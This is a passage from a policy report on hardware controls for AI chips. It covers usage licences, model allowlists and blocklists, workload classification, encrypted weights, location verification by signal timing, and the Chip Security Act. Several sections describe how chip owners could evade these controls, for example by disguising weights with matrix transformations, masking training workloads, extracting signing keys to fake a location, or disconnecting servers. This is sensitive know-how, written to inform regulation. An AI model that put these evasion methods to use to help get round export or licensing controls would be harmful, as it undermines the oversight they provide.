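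Intel's experience is more encouraging, though it tests something different. Since 2023, its Intel On Demand programme has let customers pay to turn on extra features in some server processors after buying them. The processor receives a digital licence and activates circuits it already contains. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite the programme as a precedent for offline licensing, and it does show that a manufacturer can deliver licences to chips in ordinary commercial use. But the locked features mostly speed up jobs such as compressing or encrypting data, so someone who broke the lock would only avoid a fee. The rest of the processor works without a licence, so a missing one doesn't shut down a customer's business.

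### Who holds the keys

The designs need different changes to the hardware:

| Design | New hardware or an update | What the hardware must store | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence in firmware | Update, if the chip verifies its firmware | Regulator's public key, chip ID and a record of used licences | One flaw can unlock every chip |
| Off-switch blocks | New chip | Public key, fixed in the circuits | No sealed boundary around the blocks |
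| Guarantee processor | New processor and sealed enclosure | Secret key for signing reports | Single point of failure |
| Link limits | Network equipment now, new chips for a stronger version | Approved partners, if the chip enforces the limit | Training methods that need little communication |

RAND's offline licensing would require more than an update but less than a new chip. It could use the counters in existing GPUs, but Ansari says it would need additional logic to compare their counts with the limit in the licence.

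The three licensing designs also need an authority to sign the licences. Petrie argues that this authority should not be the chip maker, which might approve doubtful customers to avoid the bad publicity of refusing them. The maker could still deliver the licences, since its servers already send updates to its customers.

Thieves would have a strong motive to steal the authority's secret key, because it would let them license any number of chips. Taking apart a chip would not reveal the key, since the chip needs only the public one. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several organisations to sign each licence. If six of nine regulators had to sign, a thief would have to steal six keys. But if four regulators were offline, or wanted to block renewals for political reasons, no chip could get a new licence.

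The manufacturer's keys need protection too, because anyone who can sign firmware can sign a version without the counter. In early 2022 a hacking group stole internal files from Nvidia and demanded that it remove the mining limiter. The group published two of the company's certificates for signing software, and other criminals soon used them to make malware look legitimate.

An attacker could also try to destroy every copy of the authority's signing key. If that happened, chips with the matching public key fixed in their circuits could never receive another licence. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several countries or regions, on devices made for storing keys. An attack on the network would be less serious, because the authority could send licences by satellite or have someone carry them to the data centre on a drive.

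The law would also have to say what happens when the authority stops working. The US government shut down for 43 days in late 2025. A similar shutdown that kept the authority from renewing six-day licences would idle most of the country's AI chips for over a month. Letting chips run when they cannot get a licence would avoid this, but then anyone could escape the limit by unplugging the network cable. The chips therefore have to stop when they cannot get a licence, and the authority needs a substitute that can take over within days.

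An independent body, such as a court or a central bank, could hold emergency licences and release them if the regulator failed. Issuing longer licences would be simpler, but the regulator would then have to wait longer for them to run out if it wanted to stop a dangerous use. Owners might also save up unused licences in case of a future cut-off. To prevent this, Petrie proposes making each chip prove that it has used its old licences before the regulator issues new ones.

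## Chips that run only authorised models

A usage licence limits how much work a chip does, but not which model it runs. To block a particular model, a GPU would need information it doesn't normally get. The computer it is attached to sends it blocks of numbers and short programs that multiply one block by another, and nothing in them names the model. Leaked models, lawful models and many scientific simulations all rely heavily on this multiplication.

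A government could restrict which models a chip runs by using a blocklist or an allowlist. With a blocklist, the chip would run everything except models it recognised as banned. With an allowlist, it would run only models that an approved body had digitally signed, much as a games console runs only games that its maker has signed. Either way, something in or next to the chip has to check the model. The guarantee processor in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* is one candidate, because it sits between the AI chip and the rest of the machine and can read all the data and instructions that pass between them.

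### Blocklists

A regulator would fingerprint each banned model and send the chips a signed list of the fingerprints. When someone loaded a model, the checking processor would sample the weights as they arrived, calculate their fingerprint and compare it with every entry. If it found a close match, it would block the weights. At 1.5 MB per fingerprint, the size Bin Adil and Aamir achieved, a list of a thousand models would take up 1.5 GB.

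Each chip receives only part of a large model. On an eight-GPU server, each GPU might hold an eighth of a trillion-parameter model. The software can assign different layers to each GPU or split every layer across all eight. The chips would have to combine samples of their weights before any of them could identify the whole model.

A more serious problem is that the owner controls the software that loads the weights. A layer of a model multiplies a matrix of weights, W, by a list of numbers, x. The owner can pick another matrix, A, that has an inverse, and store WA instead of W:

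(WA)(A⁻¹x) = Wx

The result is the same, but WA may look nothing like W. If A only reorders and rescales the columns, it adds almost no computation. A better fingerprint could recognise weights changed in this way, but the owner could then choose a more complicated A. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists identifying obfuscated weights among the problems that on-chip checks would have to overcome.

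The chip could look at the pattern of work instead, such as the number of layers and the sizes of the matrices. Researchers have worked out a model's architecture from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable, so the pattern is detectable. But it identifies only the architecture, not the weights, so every fine-tuned version of an open model has the same pattern as the original. A closed model with an unusual layout would be easier to recognise, but padding its matrices with zeros would disguise it.

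A blocklist would mostly catch people who don't know what they have, such as a company that downloads a fine-tuned copy of a listed model under a new name. It would not affect other users, which is a great advantage. A researcher's own model, for example, would run normally because it would not match anything on the list.

### Allowlists

Under an allowlist, a developer would send its model to the approving body, which would test it, calculate a hash of the weights and the code that runs them, and sign the hash. Whenever someone loaded the model, the chips would calculate the hash again and check the signature against a public key stored in their hardware. If each of eight GPUs could hash its share at 2 GB per second, checking a 500 GB model would take about half a minute.

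Most of the parts needed for chips that run only authorised models exist. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares chip licensing to Secure Boot, which many personal computers use to check the signatures on their firmware. *Ascend-CC* (2024) describes a design in which one of Huawei's AI chips checks a model's layers, weights and compiled code before running them. The design is meant to protect the user from a data centre that might tamper with the model, but a government could use a similar check with a key it chose. Chip makers normally decide which system software their chips accept, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that they may be able to transfer that power to another body.

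Disguising leaked weights would not get them past an allowlist, because any change would invalidate the signature. The allowlist's weakness is that approved software could still run them. A console mainly has to check programs, but a model is mostly data, so if the chip checked only programs, anyone could load leaked weights into an approved one. Even if the chip also checked models, someone could run a model one layer at a time through an approved physics program that multiplies whatever matrices its user supplies. A strict allowlist would therefore have to cover scientific computing as well as AI.

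Now suppose a doctoral student trains a small model to read X-rays. Nobody has signed it, so the chip won't run it. In fact the student could not have trained it in the first place, because training changes the weights at every step and each new version would need its own signature. The regulator would have to make an exception, and each of the obvious ones has a cost:

- It could give registered laboratories a certificate that lets their chips run unsigned models, as console makers do for game studios. The student would have to apply for one, and a dishonest laboratory could use its certificate to run a leaked model.
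- It could exempt small models, for instance those that take up less than 20 GB on a chip. Someone could then split the 500 GB model among 25 or so chips, unless the chips also checked what their neighbours were running.
- It could let anyone with a verified identity sign their own models, and cancel the signatures of people who abused this. The leaked model would run until somebody noticed, but there would be a name attached to it.

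The last option seems the least harmful to research, and it would save the regulator from testing every model. Spending an hour reviewing each model repository on Hugging Face would take 1,600 people one year.

Experience with phones suggests that signature checks can improve. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, people commonly bypassed the iPhone's software restrictions in the early to mid-2010s, but publicly known methods now work only on phones that haven't been updated for several years. But phone owners install updates to get new features and keep their apps working, while someone who uses a server only to run a leaked model has little reason to update it.

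*Verifying International Agreements on AI* also describes a less rigid arrangement, "compliance-locked" chips. Each chip would keep signed records of the models, data and code it had used, and the regulator would renew its usage licence only if the records showed no violation. The regulator would have more time and better tools than if it checked each model as it loaded, and the student could work without asking first. But a well-disguised leaked model and the student's model would both appear in the records as unfamiliar weights.

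### Telling training from inference

A chip that can't identify a model may still be able to identify the kind of work it is doing, which researchers call workload classification. One signal is energy, since training uses about three times as much as inference for the same number of tokens. Another is the regular pattern in which GPUs exchange data when they train a model together. Ansari mentions a signal for separating AI from other computing, which is the share of a chip's instructions that multiply two numbers and add the result to a total.

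The 95% accuracy that policy papers usually cite comes from a 2022 study of ten model architectures, in which users were not trying to hide anything. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) warns that this figure may not hold for the largest models in commercial data centres.

At 95% accuracy, software that examined a million jobs would get 50,000 wrong. Suppose 1,000 of the million were unlicensed training runs, and the software was wrong 5% of the time about both lawful and unlicensed jobs:

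Unlicensed runs flagged: 1,000 × 95% = 950

Lawful jobs flagged: 999,000 × 5% = 49,950

Only about one flag in 54 would be correct. If each flag took an hour to investigate, the agency would need 28 full-time investigators to handle a million jobs a year, which might be affordable. But if chips stopped automatically whenever the software raised a flag, they would interrupt nearly 50,000 lawful jobs to stop 950 unlawful ones.

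Newer software is more accurate. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes software that detects training from nine readings Nvidia GPUs already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. In 1,404 tests on nine GPU models, it distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work. At that rate, it would still raise over 30,000 false alarms in the example, but the rate applies to 30-second samples, and combining many samples from a long job might reduce it.

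Rahman and Tajdari also ran the first systematic tests against disguised training. Over five rounds, they invented new disguises and retrained the software to recognise them. They grouped the disguises into 20 families, and the software was right 92% of the time on average against families it had not been trained on. It did worst against disguises designed by someone who knew how an earlier version worked, catching between 43% and 87% of them.

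These results depend on the readings being genuine. Someone who controls all the software on a machine could send the regulator false readings, or replay old ones from a lawful job. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem by clamping a sensor around the power cable of an H200. They separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy using five-second recordings. Weight updates were especially recognisable because they made the power dip briefly.

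They also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. They tested their software on each disguise after retraining it on the others. It caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth, a light form of fine-tuning, between 48% and 88% of the time, or at least 98% with an extra rule for detecting the power dip. They tested only one GPU, and an inspector would have to install the sensor and probably keep watching it.

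Nobody knows how well either method would work against untried disguises, or in a cluster of thousands of GPUs run by an uncooperative owner. A developer racing competitors might not accept training at half speed, but someone fine-tuning a stolen model for a few hours probably would.

Workload classification is even less useful against people who only run a leaked model. They have no need to disguise their work, because it would be correctly classified as inference, as any lawful chatbot's would be.

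A regulator unsure about a flag could slow the chip instead of stopping it. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated small circuits that restrict a GPU's on-chip memory. Making one part of that memory respond eight times more slowly cut the speed of a typical step in generating text by 80%. A similar cut would take a single user from fifty tokens a second to ten. The restriction takes effect in a fraction of a millisecond and needs little new hardware. It can slow some kinds of work more than others, but it can't target a particular model. Ma and Forzani treat when to use it as a separate problem.

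### Encrypting the weights

Developers can control where their models run without any new law, by using the trusted execution environments in recent GPUs. Nvidia calls its version Confidential Computing. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* explains how a developer can deliver a model to someone else's data centre without letting the staff there read it:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends them to the customer.
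2. The customer's server starts a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) inside the protected environment.
3. A verification service checks attestation reports from the server's processor and GPUs.
4. If the reports are in order, a key service sends the decryption key to the virtual machine, which unlocks the model in protected memory.

An allowlist restricts which models a chip can run. Encrypting a model keeps it from running on unapproved chips, but approved chips can still run any other model.

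Encryption protects the weights only until someone gets a readable copy, which anyone can then run on an ordinary GPU without a key or attestation. A thief who took the encrypted file would have 500 GB of useless data. Encryption could prevent leaks like Mistral's, which the company blamed on a customer's employee. It would have been less suitable for LLaMA, because many researchers wanted to examine and modify the weights themselves.

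The developer can also cut off a customer by withholding the key. But attestation normally happens only when the workload starts, according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. A server already running the model would therefore continue until it restarted, unless the developer required regular renewal.

In Nvidia's reference design, the developer doesn't see the customer's questions or the model's answers. This privacy appeals to hospitals and banks, but it makes the system less safe because the developer can no longer watch for misuse as it can with hosted access.

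Trusted execution environments can also prove which model a service is running. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) proposes this for customers who suspect that a provider has substituted a cheaper model. A regulator could ask a cloud company for the same kind of proof to show that it was offering only approved models. The regulator would then have to trust the chip maker instead of the cloud company.

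### How many GPUs it covers, and how much it slows them

This protection can now cover several GPUs at once. Older studies, and Ansari in April 2026, give an outdated limit of one GPU, which would make it useless for the largest models. On the H100 and H200, Nvidia offers a mode that protects eight GPUs together but does not encrypt the links between them. On the B200 and B300, the protection covers up to eight GPUs and encrypts the links too. Nvidia says that its newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protection to a rack of 72 GPUs, and the system is in full production.

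A single server or rack can run the trillion-parameter model. Training it on 35,000 GPUs would take nearly 500 such racks, and the developer would have to secure the connections between them separately.

Measurements of the slowdown vary widely. Nvidia advertises up to 98% of normal performance. Two companies that work on confidential computing have published their own tests, one in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) and the other in *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026).

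| Test | GPUs | Work | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | B300 | Inference, 397-billion-parameter model | 1.0–7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Inference, well configured | 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Inference, badly configured | 30–40% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Inference, ordinary software | 13–27% |

The differences come mostly from software. Yin and Wang measured the GPU's arithmetic at 99.8% of normal speed. The delays arise when data or commands pass between the main processor and the GPU, because the machine has to encrypt them and can't send as many at once. Programs that send many small pieces slow down the most. In one of Yin and Wang's tests, changing a single setting recovered 57% of the lost speed.

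For inference, the cost is therefore modest if the operator has competent engineers. On a B200 server that rents for $50 an hour, a 3% loss costs $1.50 an hour. The cost is higher for training, because GPUs have to encrypt the large amounts of data they exchange. If the percentage loss were the same on 35,000 GPUs as on eight, it would add $30 million to $40 million to the cost of the $280 million training run. A developer might still pay that to protect a model worth billions.

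### When the owner is the adversary

All of these methods work better against someone who rents a chip than against someone who owns it. A cloud customer controls only their own programs, while the cloud company controls the machine and usually wants to obey the law. The owner of a private server controls the machine, the building and who can enter it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that researchers with physical access to protected hardware have broken protections of this kind. So an owner who wants to defeat them can work on their own chips in private for as long as it takes.

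The performance tests do not show how strong the protection is. Asad and Grunseid state that they did not examine security. They describe data in the GPU's memory as encrypted, but Yin and Wang say that access controls protect it and that data is encrypted only when it leaves the GPU. Yin and Wang also found that the owner of a B300 server still runs the software that manages the links between GPUs, and customers cannot yet use attestation to verify that software.

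If each chip needs a separate attack, breaking a blocklist or an allowlist mainly affects the chips that were attacked. The owner of an eight-GPU server would have to unlock all eight GPUs, and the owner of another server would have to start again. With encrypted weights, however, one successful attack on one server produces a readable copy that everyone else can run.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of places that hold the model. Suppose a developer sends encrypted weights to 1,000 customers, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking them in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 63%. With ten customers, it is 1%. For its most dangerous models, a developer would do better to use a few data centres whose owners it trusts and can inspect, and to treat encryption as a second line of defence.

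## Verifying where chips are

Export licences and chip registers work only if officials can find out where chips go. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that BIS has no idea which chips to investigate once they are overseas. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Congress may soon require exporters to check where their chips are, possibly by having the chips answer messages over the internet. This could help catch smugglers, but a chip's location doesn't reveal which model it is running.

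### Timing a reply

A chip could report its position from GPS satellites, but the signals often don't reach inside a data centre, and researchers have faked them with about $200 of equipment. A more secure method is to time the chip's reply to a message. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be.

A trusted server at a known place, which engineers call a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its own secret key and returns it. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives and checks the signature to confirm that the reply came from that chip. The number must be new each time, or the owner could answer with an old signed reply stored on a computer close to the landmark.

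Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond (ms). The message has to go there and back, so:

Distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the reply takes 10 ms, the limit is:

200 km per ms × 10 ms ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The chip is therefore within about 1,000 km of the landmark, and may be much closer. Each extra millisecond of delay raises this limit by 100 km, even if the chip spent that time calculating its signature.

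*Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024), a study from the think tank IAPS, applies the formula to round-trip times measured between data centres. A message takes about 9.3 ms to go from Osaka to Tokyo and back, so a chip in Tokyo could show that it was within 933 km of Osaka. That circle includes much of South Korea and part of North Korea, but not China.

If someone moved the chip to Shanghai, the round trip would take about 48 ms and the limit would rise to 4,848 km, a range that includes both Tokyo and most of China. Shanghai is about 1,400 km from Osaka, so a signal in a straight cable could make the round trip in 14 ms. The network causes the rest of the delay, and a chip in Tokyo with a poor connection might take just as long. Its owner could also delay the reply on purpose. So although a fast reply proves that a chip is nearby, a late one is at most a reason for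 officials to investigate.

### Narrowing the area

With several landmarks, the chip must be where all of their circles overlap. Suppose two landmarks are 1,500 km apart and each gets a reply in 10 ms. Their circles overlap in a region about 500 km wide and 1,300 km long, about a seventh the area of either circle. A third landmark could rule out much of that region.

Ordinary network delay makes every circle larger than it should be. Internet traffic follows routes that network companies have agreed on, and these are often indirect. Brass and Aarne describe a message from Moscow to New York that passes through Stockholm, Munich and Stockholm again, travelling 11,050 km instead of 7,500 km. They also found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took 356 ms on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. Under the formula, 356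 ms gives a limit of 35,600 km. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so that reply would not rule out any location.

A later design document with the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describes how to reduce the error. Each landmark sends about 20 messages and keeps the fastest reply, because congestion can only lengthen a trip. The landmarks also time messages to one another. Since the distances between them are known, these timings give an estimate of how far a message normally travels in a given time on the local networks, which makes the circles smaller. The document cites studies that achieved an accuracy of about 100 km, using 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States.

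These smaller circles are estimates rather than physical limits. About one in 20 of the landmarks' own measurements falls outside them, so the document recommends repeating the check over hours or days before flagging a chip.

An accuracy of 100 km is enough to show that a chip is in Brazil, but it may not be enough near a border. Kaliningrad, in Russia, is about 100 km from Gdańsk, in Poland. A landmark in Gdańsk would need a reply from the chip within 1 ms to rule out Kaliningrad.

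### Faking a location

Sending the reply through another country only lengthens the trip, so it doesn't help a smuggler. Leasing "dark fibre", a spare cable that avoids the usual detours, could make a chip seem closer than it is if the landmarks estimate distance from ordinary traffic. But the chip still can't be farther away than the basic limit allows, because that limit already assumes a perfectly straight cable.

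A radio or laser link could beat that limit, because signals travel through air at almost 300,000 km per second. Officials could use that speed in the formula, but the limit for the Tokyo chip would rise to 1,400 km, just enough to include Shanghai. Brass and Aarne think that under this stricter rule, perhaps more than half of the checks on honestly located chips would be inconclusive. More landmarks would help, and with one in Tokyo, officials could easily rule out China.

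An owner who extracted the chip's secret key could defeat any version of the check by having a computer in Tokyo answer for a chip in Shanghai. The same problem arises if the key leaves the GPU by accident. Most GPUs can't communicate with landmarks directly, so the main processor in the same machine relays their messages. That processor must not be able to copy the key or sign for the GPU.

An attacker could also target the landmarks. Brass and Aarne cite a study in which an attacker who controlled a third of them could shift the estimated location by about 700 km.

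The easiest way to evade a location check is to disconnect the chip. The check therefore achieves little unless failing to respond has consequences, such as an inspection, a halt to further sales or, if the chip requires a usage licence, a chip that stops working.

### Cost and value to enforcement

Brass and Aarne estimate that a few dozen landmarks would be enough for the whole world, and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. They allow $1,500 to $3,000 to install each landmark and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run it. At the top of those ranges, 36 landmarks would cost $810,000 over three years.

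Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a much higher estimate from the same think tank, of 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Even the highest figure would buy only about 180 to 300 of Nvidia's newer GPUs, so the landmarks are cheap compared with the chips they check. But neither estimate seems to include the cost of investigators to follow up late replies.

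The most thorough recent assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It compares methods on four criteria: how accurate the method is, how well it resists tampering, how easily officials can repeat it and whether they can verify the result. Timed messages and physical inspections came out best, ahead of video inspections, inventory software and having owners mail in chips for examination. Physical inspections cost more as the number of chips grows, so CSET recommends using timed messages for routine checks and sending inspectors to investigate leads.

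CSET concludes that the cost would be "feasible but non-trivial" and that the system would help enforcement by producing leads and making smuggling more expensive. But it warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart. An extra third of a millisecond in the round trip is enough to cause an error of that size.

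Leads would still be valuable to BIS, which has almost none. Fist argues that the agency could set aside the chips that are very likely where they should be and concentrate on the rest. If 98% of 100,000 exported chips gave fast replies, BIS would have 2,000 left to investigate, or 250 eight-GPU servers. Smugglers could still pass as owners with bad connections within that smaller group.

Chips change hands and a seller may lose track of them, so CSET wants one body to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be and checking that it is there. It recommends that an independent organisation, certified by BIS, operate the landmarks. This makes sense because a chip maker would otherwise be reporting on its own customers.

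### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a group including Representatives Huizenga and Foster introduced a House version. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the Senate bill would require advanced chips to have "chip security mechanisms", such as regular check-ins with a server, before export. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with it.

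The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post that quotes much of the text, shows that the definition of a mechanism had become broad. A mechanism can use software, firmware or hardware, or it can be a physical measure such as "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's premises. Timed messages are another option. The Commerce Department decides which to require, so it could comply with the law without requiring any chip to exchange timed messages with a landmark.

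The committee also gave Commerce more time:

| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Security mechanisms for exported chips | 180 days after enactment | 1 year |
| Rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | 180 days | 1 year |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years |
| Stronger mechanisms, if appropriate | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them within 2 years of the assessment |

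If the March version became law in December 2026, the first mechanisms could arrive as late as December 2027 and the stronger ones around the end of 2030. Rehman, who campaigns for a pause in AI development and has no legal training, considers this far too slow. Rehman also objects, fairly, that owners could move chips before "periodic" inspections, though Commerce could solve this by making some visits unannounced.

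The bill would not require chips to stop working in the wrong place. *The Chip Security Act*, a fact sheet from supporters, quotes a clause under which the bill may not be read as requiring anything that hinders a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The quoted clause means only that the bill does not require such features, though the fact sheet describes it as a ban on them.

Chip companies have opposed the bill from the start. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other American chip companies, joined other trade groups in calling the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asking for a feasibility study first. In March 2026 the association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

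Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia was more positive in private. He recalled Nvidia's representatives reacting in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review. He said they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

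Foster's account is second-hand, but it is supported by Transformer's report that developers had already demonstrated the method on H100s, using ordinary rented servers as landmarks. The association has a better case if "feasible" means catching a determined smuggler, because a demonstration with a cooperative owner doesn't show how the system would perform against someone with dark fibre or a stolen key.

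Congressional negotiators' text for the annual US defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (US House of Representatives, 2026), appeared on 8 December 2026. It includes the Chip Security Act, according to the Swedish news report *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (Techkoll, 2026). Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) confirm in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that businesses would face new requirements to track their chips. The bill also contains the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

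As of 9 December, the defence bill was due to go to the House Rules Committee, and the full House could vote that week. The Senate and the president would still have to approve it. Negotiators often change a bill's details when they fold it into a larger one, so the March deadlines may not be final.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has begun to track some chips before the law requires it. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, free software that lets data-centre operators monitor their GPUs. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the software estimates location from data the servers report and from communication delays.

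On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use the software, so that they could verify their chips' identity and location in BIS audits. Nvidia said the software already covered more than 100,000 GPUs and that it would continue to check customers' sites after delivery. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, expects the new policies to matter most to Nvidia's partners in South-East Asian countries such as Malaysia and Singapore.

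Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smuggling was happening. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) contrasts this with his statement in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion".

The requirement matters because a neocloud that wants more chips has a strong reason to cooperate. It also weakens an early objection in Tech Policy Press that tracking chips in real time is not feasible at scale. However, 100,000 GPUs is less than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have taken to China in two years, and smugglers are the least likely to install the software. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to operators that refuse. The software also relies on signed reports that are available only on the B200 generation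 and later, not on the H100 or H200.

### What a location check shows about a leaked model

A regulator can use location verification to learn where a chip is, but not what it is running. An eight-GPU server in Frankfurt running a stolen copy of the trillion-parameter model would pass every check, because the chip signs only a random number, which contains no information about the software.

The check also doesn't show who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press similarly argues that a chip's location means little without context. The GPUs that ByteDance used in Norway really were there, so a perfect location check would have found nothing wrong. Shepardson and Freifeld report that the defence bill deals with this separately, by requiring Commerce to license remote access to AI chips.

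The Chip Security Act would not affect someone who ran a leaked model on a server in Ohio, because the March version covers only chips exported or transferred abroad. A user in another country could disconnect their server from the internet, since running a model does not require a connection. BIS might eventually notice that the server's eight chips had stopped replying, but it would have no reason to link them to a leak.

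A large operation would be easier to notice. If a distributor in Malaysia bought 2,500 GPUs, enough for the 10,000 agents in the earlier example, and the GPUs all stopped replying within a month, BIS could send an inspector and block the distributor's next order. This would make it harder for a foreign group to gather enough chips to run a leaked model on a large scale, even if BIS never learned which model it was.

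## What chip controls would cost, how long they would take and what they would miss

Checking locations with timed messages could begin fairly soon, but most of the controls that researchers want to build into chips are much further off. In a survey of 20 hardware mechanisms, published in April 2026, Ansari rated how close each one was to being usable:

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
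| Deployable now | Products or working prototypes exist | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, site inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Identity checks on cloud customers, chip registers, location checks in software |
| Needs research and development | Plausible, but without a working prototype | FLOP meters on the chip, off-switches, guarantee processors, licences that hardware enforces |
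| Speculative | A concept only | Training runs that need several governments' digital signatures, link limits inside the chip |

The mechanisms that are ready mostly let officials see what chip owners are doing, or depend on a company or an inspector to act. Those that could stop a chip without anyone's cooperation are the least developed. Ansari found that, as of April, nobody had manufactured the off-switch blocks or the guarantee processor, or tested them against a physical attack.

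These ratings are one academic's reading of published work, so they would miss any progress that chip makers or intelligence agencies have made in secret. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view. Ansari's finding that trusted execution environments are limited to one GPU is already out of date. Nvidia had customers who would pay for that improvement, but customers seem unlikely to pay extra for a chip that a regulator can switch off.

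### Time to build and spread

A study by Onni Aarne and colleagues estimates that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip controls, and that the controls would take about 4 more years to become widespread. This is the usual estimate, and Ansari relies on it. The total is about five and a half to eight years, so a programme that started in December 2026 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

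A government can impose a new design on most of the world's chips only while a few companies make them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most complex machines it uses, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, by the research group Epoch AI. Ansari expects this leverage to fade by about 2032 on a pessimistic view and 2036 on an optimistic one, as China builds its own factories and developers learn to train models across scattered sites. On the pessimistic view, even the fastest programme would finish just as the leverage disappeared.

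Ansari advises governments to pay for the research now and not to pass laws that assume the devices exist, because unenforceable rules damage a regulator's credibility. This is good advice, and the March version of the Chip Security Act broadly fits it.

### The chips already in use

New hardware rules do not change the chips that people already own. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025, about half of them Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the combined computing power of all these chips at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s.

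Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, adding about 10 million H100-equivalents. It also finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that rate held through 2026, another 25 million would bring the total to about 40 million by the end of that year.

Rapid growth helps a regulator, because new chips soon outnumber old ones. Suppose the stock doubles every year, which is slower than it has grown recently, and every new chip has the control:

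Uncontrolled share after n years = 1 ÷ 2ⁿ

After four years, uncontrolled chips would be about 6% of the total, or about 20% if growth slowed to 50% a year.

Unlicensed training gets harder as old chips become a smaller share of the stock. The example training run used 35,000 GPUs, about 0.2% of a stock of 15 million. If frontier runs grew in step with the stock, a comparable run four years later would need 16 times as much computing power. An unlicensed developer would have to gather and connect about one in every 27 of the old chips, which would be hard to hide. Old chips are also poorly suited to frontier training. Epoch AI found that the last frontier model trained on a leading chip typically appears 3.9 years after the chip's release.

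The number of chips needed to run a leaked model doesn't grow, and one eight-GPU server is enough to run a stolen copy of the trillion-parameter model. Nvidia's roughly 10 million chips would fill 1.25 million such servers. Some of those chips have too little memory and some have probably failed, but even if governments controlled or scrapped 99.9% of the servers, 1,250 would remain.

Waiting for old chips to wear out would take years. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service. As data centres upgrade, they will sell some of their old chips second-hand, and a control on new chips would make these more attractive to anyone trying to avoid it. A government could offer to buy old chips back, but 15 million H100-equivalents at half the H100's 2022 price of $34,000 would cost $255 billion. A firmware update would be far cheaper and would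 reach most large data centres, whose owners want to obey the law, but the owner of a hidden server would not install it.

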